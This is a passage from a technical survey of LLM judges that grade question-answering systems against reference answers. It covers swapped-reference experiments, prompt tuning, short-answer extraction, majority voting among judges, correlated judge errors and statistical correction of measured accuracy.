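Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30 points and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 24. GPT-5, the newest judge tested, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, although Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges.

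### Different errors behind similar accuracies

GPT-4o's judgments were far from random, even though its accuracy of 49.8% is about what coin-tossing would give. The next table splits the SciQ results for swapped references, again with random swaps, into the two pairings.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepted the original answer, which contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
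| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 15% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen-3-4B with reasoning | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% |

A judge that only followed the reference would score 100% and 0%, and one that relied only on its own knowledge would score close to 0% and 100%. GPT-4o rejected almost everything, so in effect it required an answer to agree with the reference and also be true. Llama-3.3-70B came closer to relying only on its own knowledge. The small Qwen model with reasoning usually accepted an answer that either agreed with the reference or was true.

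If a benchmark has some faulty references, GPT-4o's habit would penalise every system on the affected questions. The small Qwen model's habit would mostly credit true answers, although the experiment counts this as an error. RPAG therefore measures how closely a judge follows the reference, and a judge with a large gap could still be more useful if the references are often wrong.

### Evidence on the cause

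Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' reliance on knowledge from training, and several of their results support this. Swapping in a famous person caused larger drops than swapping in an obscure one. A model with extensive knowledge of Dwayne Johnson can rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it has less reason to rule out an unfamiliar name. The gap was also smaller on questions whose answers change quickly, where a model's knowledge is probably less firm.

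They also read 50 of GPT-4o's written explanations from cases where asking for reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model overrode the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the random swap had replaced "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell". The judge called the reference incorrect and rejected a candidate that matched it.

The evaluator-knowledge swap is harder to interpret. When the judge's own answer replaced the original reference on NQ-Open, the judge graded about equally well against either reference. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their own knowledge. But the original reference disagreed with the judge's answer in these cases, so disagreement alone apparently doesn't make a judge ignore a reference. The judge may have failed to recall the original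 answer but treated it as credible when it appeared in the prompt.

### Prompts that try to enforce the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The table averages the gap over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Gap with random swaps (points) | Gap with plausible swaps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 14 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 24 | 12 |
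| Graded examples that include swapped references | 34 | 16 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39 | 8 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several attempts | 41 | 6 |

Explicitly telling the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge, and that it must not override the reference, removed a third of the gap for random swaps but had little effect for plausible ones. Prompting GPT-4o to reason reduced the gap for plausible swaps from 14 points to 8, but on SciQ it widened the gap for random swaps from 49 points to 66. The two Qwen models trained to reason did better than their ordinary versions even with random swaps, so prompting GPT-4o to reason does not have the same effect as using a reasoning model.

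The wording of the standard prompt also affects the gaps. With the prompt from the 2023 study by Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, GPT-4o's gaps averaged 49 and 26 points.

### From absurd references to outdated and incomplete ones

Random swaps can produce references that nobody would record as correct, such as one that gives the number of University of California campuses as 126 instead of 10. A judge might reasonably treat such a reference as a mistake in the prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their references can look implausible, but argue that a judge should follow the reference regardless. Their method is a fair test of whether judges follow the reference they are given, but it doesn't show how often judges ignore the references in real benchmarks.

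Plausible swaps are a better guide to this, and their effects are milder. Averaged over the four datasets, the drop shrank from 33 points to 5 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 30 to 7 for Qwen-3-30B. But accuracy is an average over two pairings and can hide a serious problem in one of them. With plausible swapped references, GPT-4o was 89.6% accurate on FreshQA, yet it rejected 20% of the answers that matched the reference there and 40% on SciQ. GPT-5 rejected none on FreshQA and 0.2% on SciQ.

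The plausible-swap results apply most directly to references newer than the judge's training data. If a country's president has changed since the judge was trained, the reference gives a believable name that contradicts the judge's knowledge, much as in a plausible swap. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes the same risk with a hypothetical judge that prefers outdated advice about COVID-19. The small gap on fast-changing questions suggests that the risk is lower for facts that a model has learned to treat as temporary.

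When the reference is older than the judge's knowledge, it is no longer desirable for the judge to follow it. If a taller building opens and the reference answer is still "Burj Khalifa", a judge that overrules the reference gives credit to up-to-date systems, but the swapped-reference study would count this as a failure.

The study provides almost no evidence about incomplete reference sets, because none of its four pairings contains a true reference and a different true candidate. For example, "Peking" and "Jicheng" are both correct, but a judge that follows every swapped reference could still either accept or reject "Jicheng" when the only reference is "Peking".

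Data on how often judges overrule ordinary references are scarce. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) includes a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each based on a single reference. One verdict, in which the judge ignored the reference, was counted as wrong. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answered it as a question about who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer explained that the two characters have no names, which fits a more obvious reading of the question, and the judge accepted it. Calling that an error seems harsh. With only 30 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as 17%.

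### What judges lose without a good reference

Whether judges follow the reference would matter little if they knew the answers to most questions. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this on harder material. They wrote 160 business and finance questions with expert reference answers, corrected the faulty references in the MT-Bench benchmark, and collected human verdicts on 1,200 model responses. They also checked whether each judge could answer the questions itself.

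The table gives Cohen's kappa between judges and human experts. Krumdick and colleagues report two sets of results, separated here by a slash.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
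| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.37 | 0.78 / 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, judges are poor at grading answers to questions they can't answer themselves. A correct reference restores most of the lost agreement, so judges evidently do use references on questions they would have got wrong. References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones if people had confirmed that they were correct.

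Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges wrong references and a prompt stating that the reference is always correct. The judges then rejected many correct responses. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can mislead judges more than an irrelevant one. This fits the milder results for plausible swaps, since judges in both studies tended to follow a wrong reference if it was believable. GPT-4o sometimes overruled even believable references. When a reference mixed up the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted a response that contradicted the reference. None of the other four judges did this. In most other cases where judges accepted a response despite a wrong reference, they had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the two texts agreed.

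More recent judges also need references. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tests judges on perovskite solar cell calculations whose correct answers a program had computed.

| Judge | Reference shown | Agreement with the computed labels | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
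| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 85.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without reference answers, Claude Opus 5.5 was no more accurate than a far smaller model that had them. The questions required difficult calculations, and a strong judge would probably do better from memory on trivia.

Without a reference, the more common problem seems to be that judges accept wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found this in three languages. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and these changes were generally improvements when compared with human labels.

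### A judge that corrected the reference

In *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024) prompt the judge to use its "internal knowledge" along with the references, and to accept a candidate if either supports it. The judge explains its reasoning and gives a verdict three times, and the majority verdict counts.

Their main example is the question "Who lived in Jamestown before the arrival of the English?", for which the reference is "Uninhabited". A system answered "Virginia Algonquians". The judge accepted this as a fact about the area in two of the three explanations and rejected it in the third because it contradicted the reference, so the answer passed by majority vote.

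The reference is defensible if "Jamestown" means the site of the fort, because the island where the English settled had no permanent residents in 1607, although the land belonged to an Algonquian people. The judge's answer, drawn from its own knowledge, is also acceptable, but that knowledge did not settle which reading of the question was intended.

On 301 NQ-Open questions, Kamalloo and colleagues' method corrected most exact-match errors caused by incomplete references but had little effect on those caused by wrong references. Its success on the Jamestown question was therefore not typical. It may be easier for a judge to add an answer to a reference it rates as true than to contradict one it rates as false. With this method, the small open model Zephyr-7B ranked 12 answering systems much as humans did (Kendall's tau of 0.81).

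### Three policies for doubtful references

The people who run a benchmark can tell the judge to follow the reference strictly, tell it to treat the reference as one example of a correct answer, or have disputed answers checked against sources. The table shows the verdict each policy should produce, assuming the judge's knowledge and the sources are accurate unless stated otherwise.

| Situation | Follow strictly | Treat as an example | Check disputed answers |
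|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate is a correct answer missing from the references | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| The reference is wrong and the candidate is right | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| The candidate repeats a wrong reference | Accept | Accept | Reject, if someone disputes it |
| The reference is newer than the judge's knowledge and the candidate matches it | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The candidate is false, but the judge believes it | Reject | Accept | Reject |

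Strict grading is the right choice when the reference defines what counts as correct, as it does for questions about imagined events, a company's private documents, or facts newer than the judge. It also suits calculations and carefully written questions with a single answer. For example, the prompt that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used to label their data includes the instruction "Do not rely on external knowledge." GPT-4o's results show that such an instruction is not always enough, so the choice of model also matters. The human annotators in *No Free Labels* also followed a strict rule, but they recorded any mistakes they noticed in the references so that someone could correct them later.

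Treating the reference as one example of a correct answer suits questions about well-known, stable facts whose reference sets are incomplete, as in much of NQ-Open. The judge should use its own knowledge only to accept additional answers. If it can also reject an answer that matches the reference, it will repeat GPT-4o's errors on SciQ. FactForm, the form-based evaluator from the previous section, has a similar safeguard.

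Whether this policy reduces errors depends on how many of the non-matching answers are correct. Let that share be $p$, and suppose that a judge relying on its own knowledge accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones. Strict grading gets a share $p$ of these answers wrong, while the more permissive policy gets $(1-p)a + pb$ wrong. The permissive policy is better when

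$$p > \frac{a}{1 + a - b}$$

The threshold is 14% with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on the solar-cell questions and 43% with Qwen3-8B's. Feng, Zhang and Chen estimate that $p$ is about 30% on EVOUNA, so if these error rates carried over to that dataset, the policy would help with Claude Opus 5.5 and hurt with Qwen3-8B. The error rates may not carry over, because trivia is easier to recall and because seeing a reference could make a judge more cautious about other answers.

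The permissive policy also has a drawback when many answers are acceptable but the judge sees only one reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped judges on single-answer questions. But when judges checked news summaries against the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had provided. For long, open-ended answers, source material is therefore likely to be more useful to the judge than a single reference answer.

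Checking sources is the most reliable policy if the sources are good, but also the most expensive. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, reduce the cost by searching only when the judge is unsure. The judge first grades an answer from its own knowledge, and the system measures its uncertainty $U_1$. If that is above a threshold $t_1$, the system searches the web and the judge grades again, with uncertainty $U_2$:

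$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_1 & \text{if } U_1 \le t_1 \\ v_2 & \text{if } U_1 > t_1 \text{ and } U_2 \le t_2 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Badshah and colleagues use labelled answers to choose the thresholds, so that an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a target. For example, 10 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a 95% upper limit of about 16%, which meets a 20% target but not a 15% one. With a 20% target on TriviaQA, one judge settled about 45% of cases without a search.

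This method is meant for grading without references, but its guarantee still depends on them. The labels used to choose the thresholds come from comparing answers with stored references, so if "Jicheng" is missing from the reference set, a judge that accepts it is marked wrong. To avoid this, people would have to check at least the labels of answers that don't match a reference.

A benchmark that already has references can reduce the work further by checking only the answers that match no reference but that the judge rates as correct. The judge also does not need to read whole documents. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. Choosing the right source matters more, since a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

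If a check confirms that an answer such as "Jicheng" is correct, that answer belongs in the reference set, and every system's answers need regrading against the new set. Otherwise, only the systems whose answers happened to trigger a check benefit from the correction.

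## Adapting a judge to an application

A judge has to apply a benchmark's policy on doubtful references to a particular set of answers. A company testing a support chatbot may have long, polite answers and one reference per question, while a trivia benchmark has two-word answers and a dozen aliases for each. Cao and colleagues argue that existing LLM judges adapt poorly to differences in language models' answer styles and in whether applications store one correct answer or several.

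People who run a judge can tune its prompt on examples, remove the style from each answer before grading it, or combine the verdicts of several judges. They can also use a fine-tuned verifier such as xVerify.

### Tuning the prompt on examples

Cao and colleagues start from a six-level scale for the similarity of two texts, taken from research on sentence similarity. The table pairs the scale with invented answers to the question "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", for which the reference answer is "9 November 1989".

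| Score | Meaning | Possible candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely equivalent | November 9, 1989 |
| 0.8 | Mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences | 9 November 1989, late in the evening |
| 0.6 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing | November 1989 |
| 0.4 | Not equivalent, but with some shared details | 10 November 1989 |
| 0.2 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | 13 August 1961 |
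| 0 | On different topics | Mount Everest |

The scale sensibly puts a vague answer above a wrong one, but it has no level for a correct answer that differs from the reference. If a question asks for any country that borders Switzerland and the reference is "France", the answer "Italy" is correct but would get about 0.2.

The scale forms the initial prompt. Three language-model agents, each with its own job, then improve it:

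1. The sample-selection agent groups the available answers into clusters of similar texts and picks one at random from each. If an application has no graded answers yet, people or a language model write a few.
2. The evaluation agent tries the current prompt on these examples, gives it an overall score, and writes feedback on the examples it got wrong.
3. The rewriting agent revises the prompt in light of the feedback.
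4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the score reaches a chosen threshold or the loop has run ten times.

The final prompt keeps the scale and adds examples, a fuller explanation of the task, and instructions on adjusting scores in response to feedback. These instructions look like a leftover from the loop, since a judge grading a new answer receives no feedback.

Cao and colleagues compared their judge with two widely used toolkits. RAGAS takes a weighted average of two scores: the semantic similarity of the candidate and the reference, and their factual similarity, for which a language model compares the claims in the two texts. Continuous-Eval has a language model give a single correctness score, guided by worked examples and a description of what each score means. The comparison used only the language-model part of RAGAS, so the results below are not for the full RAGAS score.

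The first test used Instruct-QA, the set of human verdicts in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* on answers from three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge throughout, and GPT-4 rewrote the prompts. A second test used STSB, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity.

| Judge | Area under the ROC curve, Instruct-QA | Correlation with human ratings, STSB |
|---|---|---|
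| Initial prompt | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| RAGAS, language-model part | 0.79 | below 0.51 |
| Continuous-Eval | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Initial prompt with three examples added | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Prompt after rewriting | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The judge scored a random wrong answer above a random correct one 22% of the time with the initial prompt and 9% of the time with the rewritten one, counting ties as half. If the test covered all 1,200 graded responses, each area has a margin of error of 0.02 or 0.03. The small differences among the first four rows may therefore be due to chance, but the rewritten prompt is clearly ahead.

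The table does not include GPT-4 as a judge, since it wrote the improved prompts but did not grade any answers. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, the GPT-4 judge's acceptance rates correspond to an area of 0.88. Tuning the prompt thus seems to have brought GPT-3.5 up to about the level of a stronger model with an ordinary prompt. This helps anyone who has to use a cheap judge, though a stronger judge may have less to gain from tuning.

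The evidence for adaptation to answer style is weaker. The loop used one example from each of the three datasets in the test, so the result shows that a judge can adapt to datasets it was given examples from. Cao and colleagues did not hold out a dataset or an answering model to test whether the prompt would work on a new style. They also pooled all the datasets and systems into one figure, which could rise even if the judge remained unfair to the wordiest system. They did not compare questions with one reference to questions with several, so their claim about reference sets is untested.

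However, the prompt tuned on question answering also worked better on the unrelated sentence pairs in STSB, where Cao and colleagues used the prompts unchanged. This suggests that the loop partly taught the judge how to use the scale, which would help with text of any style. The judge's lead over RAGAS and Continuous-Eval on STSB means little, because the initial prompt's scale comes from the same research tradition as the STSB ratings.

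Three randomly chosen examples are also very few, and a different three could have led to a different prompt. Small changes in wording can greatly affect accuracy. *QAEval* (Yue, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3 Haiku five instructions with the same meaning and found that its accuracy on 1,000 answers ranged from 77.1% to 85.5%. Some of the gain from any prompt search may therefore come from trying several wordings and keeping a lucky one. Accuracy can also change when the model is updated. Two versions of GPT-4o, released a few months apart, were 81.7% and 87.5% accurate, so a tuned prompt needs to be checked again whenever the model changes.

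Longer instructions don't always help, either. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, tried several prompts on 100 answers to TruthfulQA questions. With a prompt that allowed only "True" or "False", three judges had kappas of 0.69 to 0.71 with human verdicts. With detailed criteria, their kappas fell to between 0.56 and 0.66. The criteria told the judges to accept whatever is literally true about the real world, which may have made them rely less on the reference. In the prompt trials on EVOUNA, step-by-step reasoning helped with wordy answers but hurt with terse ones. Instructions therefore have to suit the answers being judged, and checking that they do requires graded examples of such answers.

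### Extracting a short answer first

Another approach is to adapt the answers to the judge. For example, a small model can first reduce "The author of *Middlemarch* is George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans" to "George Eliot", so that the evaluator only has to assess the name. Yue and colleagues built QAEval, which has three parts, on this idea.

- **Extraction.** A language model with 0.5 billion parameters reads the question and the response and writes out the short answer. It does not see the reference, so it cannot simply look for a matching string. Yue and colleagues fine-tuned it on 7,889 responses, from which people had extracted the answers by hand or checked automatic extractions.
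- **Rules.** A program compares the extracted answer with the reference, ignoring case and allowing numbers to differ by 5%. It gives 1 for a full match and 0.5 if every extracted item is correct but there are fewer items than references.
- **Classifiers.** Anything that scores 0 under the rules goes to a set of eight small classifiers. A separate network looks at the question and reference and picks the two classifiers best suited to them. These also see the full response, and their combined verdict is 0, 0.5 or 1.

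The training and test answers came from ten language models and 31 datasets, mostly of questions about images, charts, textbooks and mathematics. The references average fewer than two tokens and the responses about 39, so their styles differ greatly. Yue and colleagues also gave the extracted answers to other evaluators, which isolates the effect of extraction.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on full responses | Accuracy on extracted answers |
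|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 47.5% | 79.6% |
| Match with 5% numerical tolerance | 47.6% | 87.9% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku as judge | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 87.5% | 90.6% |

After extraction, a simple matching rule did about as well as GPT-4o on the full responses. So on these questions, a language-model judge outperforms string matching mostly because it can find the answer in a response. Extraction also improved the judges' scores by two or three points, which suggests that long responses had caused them some trouble too.

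The complete QAEval system was 92.3% accurate, compared with 99.1% for a human grader. The best competitor, at 90.6%, was GPT-4o prompted to extract the short answer itself before comparing it. A strong judge may therefore not need a separate extraction model, but QAEval graded the 1,000 test answers in 140 seconds on one graphics card, while GPT-4o with this prompt took about 50 minutes.

QAEval's small lead is probably partly due to training on the same 31 datasets that the test was drawn from. The scoring also gives it an advantage over evaluators that only output "correct" or "incorrect", because some of the human labels are 0.5, which a yes/no verdict can never match.

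Extraction introduces further errors. The model may pick the wrong name from a response such as "Readers often guess Charlotte Brontë, but the novel is George Eliot's". The rules then find no match, but the classifiers can still correct the error because they receive the whole response. Errors that produce a match are more dangerous. If the response is "It was not George Eliot" and the model extracts "George Eliot", the rules give full marks and the response never reaches the classifiers. Extraction can also remove hedging, as well as units, because the annotators kept only the number where possible, so "50 cm" becomes "50". Yue and colleagues report no separate error rate for extraction, so it is unclear how often these errors occur.

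The rules also assume a particular kind of reference set. The next table applies the published algorithm to invented cases, with semicolons separating the items.

| Stored references | Extracted answer | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy; JFK | JFK | 0.5 | The missing alias counts as a missing answer |
| France; Germany; Italy | France | 0.5 | This is too low if one country is enough |
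| Kennedy; Johnson | Kennedy; Kennedy | 1 | The repeated name counts as both answers |
| 1989 | 1961 | 1 | The years differ by less than 5% |

All four scores are final, because only answers scored 0 go on to the classifiers. Such cases must have been rare in the test data, where the rules settled 477 answers and got only 14 wrong. The same rules would do much worse on a trivia benchmark with long alias lists and many dates. Yue and colleagues limit their claims to questions with unambiguous answers. Extraction can turn a chatty answer into a terse one, but the evaluator must still be told whether the references are aliases, alternatives or parts of a list.

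### Combining several judges

Judges often make different mistakes. Asked which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles, a system answered "Hermann Müller", which matched the reference. Mistral 7B, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong and wrote that the signatory was Gustav Stresemann. Two other judges could have outvoted it, provided they didn't make the same mistake.

Badshah and Sajjad (2024) used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B as judges and took the majority verdict. Each judge saw the question, the reference and the candidate answer. The same three models had written the candidate answers, to 100 questions from each of three datasets (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). Averaged over the nine combinations of answering model and dataset, the kappa with human verdicts was 0.83 for Mistral, 0.81 for Llama, 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for the majority vote.

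The vote beat the best single judge in five of the nine combinations, tied with it in two and did worse in two. It can do worse because two weaker judges can outvote a better one. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA questions, for example, Mistral had a kappa of 0.86 and the vote 0.79. With 100 answers, most of them correct, that gap is about two verdicts.

Voting this way triples the number of calls. *CLEV* makes fewer calls by using two judges for every answer and a third only when the first two disagree. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) reports results for an earlier version of the method, which had a different name.

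For yes/no verdicts, this shortcut gives exactly the same result as a vote by the same three judges. If the first two agree, they already form a majority, and if they disagree, the third judge's verdict decides. The average cost per answer is

$$c_1 + c_2 + d \, c_3$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the costs of the three judges and $d$ is the share of answers on which the first two disagree. Mistral and Llama disagreed on up to 20.3% of the answers on TriviaQA and up to 44.3% on FreshQA, so an answer required at most about 2.2 and 2.4 calls instead of three. The saving is greater if the third judge is the most expensive. Here it was GPT-3.5, the only one of the three without public weights.

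The tests used 300 questions per dataset. The table shows kappas with the human majority, averaged over four answering models.

| Dataset | Containment | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 70B | Two judges plus tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| NQ-Open | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

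The combined verdict beat each individual judge in all 16 combinations of dataset and answering model. These results look better than those of 2024, but the judges were the same three models and the voting rule is equivalent, so the difference must come from the questions, the prompts or chance. On TriviaQA the vote did worse than in 2024, with an average kappa of 0.77 instead of 0.89 for the same three answering models. The kappas there are low partly because nearly all the answers were correct, so each error lowers kappa more.

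The gain in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect", was largest on FreshQA, which has fast-changing facts. The three judges averaged between 0.72 and 0.77 individually and 0.89 together. A gain this large is possible only if the judges mostly make mistakes on different answers.

### Errors that judges share

If three judges each get 10% of answers wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

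$$3 (0.1)^2 (0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$$

of the answers. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors fall on the same answers. All three are then wrong together on 5% of the answers, no vote can correct those, and the majority's error rate is about 5.8%.

A shared error is especially hard to notice with two judges and a tie-breaker, because agreement between the first two ends the process. Even a perfect third judge would never see the answer. If the first two have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and disagree on a share $d$ of the answers, they are both wrong on a share

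$$b = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

since they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Two judges with error rates of 10% that disagree on 12% of the answers are both wrong on 4%. With the same error rates and less disagreement, $b$ would be larger, so a pair of judges that seldom disagree may simply be making the same mistakes.

Two studies from 2026 measured how much judges' errors overlap, though neither used question answering. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

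$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 when choosing between pairs of responses. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but a good deal of overlap remains.

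The gains in the *DAFE* results suggest that errors overlap less on short factual answers with references, though they still overlap. In the 2024 study, the three answering models scored 58%, 42% and 48% on TruthfulQA by the vote and 60%, 46% and 55% by human annotation. In all nine combinations, the vote's score was no higher than the humans'. One answer quoted Neil Armstrong's first words on the moon without the "a" in "a man". The human annotators accepted it and the judges rejected it, which Badshah and Sajjad count in the judges' favour. Whether the missing word matters depends on the marking rule, which voting can't determine.

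Missing instructions can also cause all the judges to make errors at the same time. In *DAFE*, the human annotators had an explicit rule to accept any response that matched at least one of several references. The judges had a general prompt with few instructions, which may explain some of their trouble with TriviaQA's long lists of aliases. Adding the rule to the prompt would take less compute than adding another judge.

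The judges' own knowledge is another common source of error. In the swapped-reference experiments by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o, Qwen-3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B each rejected most of the SciQ answers that matched a randomly swapped reference. A vote among the three could have accepted at most about 30% of these answers, although it should have accepted all of them. Outdated knowledge can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. One FreshQA question asked for the date of the last game between two American football teams. The reference was 24 November 2024, but the judge accepted a system's answer of 1 January 2023 and wrote that it matched the information provided. Badshah and Sajjad describe this as a general tendency of the judges on such questions.

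An evaluator that fails for different reasons can expose some of these errors. Containment match missed many correct answers in the *DAFE* tests, but it falsely accepted only 11 of 7,500. If a panel unanimously rejects an answer that contains the reference, as "Hermann Müller" did, the panel is probably wrong, and a person should check the answer.

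## Testing an evaluator across styles and reference sets

People who check an evaluator usually report only the share of its verdicts that are right. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports an accuracy of 97.3% for its judge on 150 answers, or four errors. This figure doesn't show whether the errors were spread across systems or were all in judging the wordiest one.

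To see why this matters, suppose a system answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and the evaluator accepts a share $s$ of its correct answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. The measured score is

$$m = a s + (1-a) f$$

Suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly, one with short answers and the other with long ones. An evaluator accepts 5% of wrong answers from either system, but it accepts 95% of the correct short answers and only 75% of the correct long ones. The short-answer system then scores 77% and the long-answer system 61%. The evaluator is 87% accurate over both systems together, but it would still give a short-answer system that was right on only 63% of questions a higher score than the long-answer system.

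### Correcting the score

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be turned around. Since $m = f + a(s - f)$,

$$a = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

In the example this gives 0.72/0.90 for the terse system and 0.56/0.70 for the wordy one, so both come out at the true 80%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its statistical behaviour in large samples. Comparing human verdicts with the judge's on the same sample of answers gives estimates of $s$ and $f$.

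The uncorrected score is too high when the true accuracy is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and too low when it is above. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers ($s = 0.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f = 0.3$), this threshold is 75%. The threshold equals Thakur and colleagues' leniency measure $P_+$. This is consistent with GPT-4 Turbo scoring accurate systems slightly too low even though it is lenient.

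Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated the 90%/30% judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the crossing point. The interval around the corrected score contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

### Separate rates for each style

The correction is valid only if $s$ and $f$ are the same for the labelled answers and the test answers, though the share of correct answers can differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues mention that length and style could influence a judge's verdicts, but their main analysis assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant.

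Suppose someone pools the labels for the two systems above and uses the average $s$ of 85% for both. The corrected scores are then 90% and 70%. The systems are equally good, but the correction widens the gap between them from 16 points to 20 because it divides any difference in measured scores by $s - f$. Using another system's error rates can also distort real scores. On EVOUNA, correcting BingChat's score with the judge's error rates on FiD's short answers gives about 54%, whereas the human score is 80%.

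Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can produce badly wrong estimates. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering multiple subjects, and two judges graded the answers. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
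|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

For Mistral Large, $s - f$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divides the raw difference by Qwen's 0.38, so it magnified an error that was already in the wrong direction. Separate corrections removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the measured score into an 11-point error in the corrected score.

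These judges were unusually poor at telling Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, and the two models may differ in more than style. However, sharing a correction also distorted the comparison in mathematics, where the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the models. The true lead was 0.3 points, but the estimates with a shared correction were −8.9 and −5.7. The lack of a significant difference in a small labelled sample is therefore weak evidence that two systems can share one correction.

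If one system answers in several styles, the correction can be applied within each style and the results added up:

$$a = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{m_k - f_k}{s_k - f_k}$$

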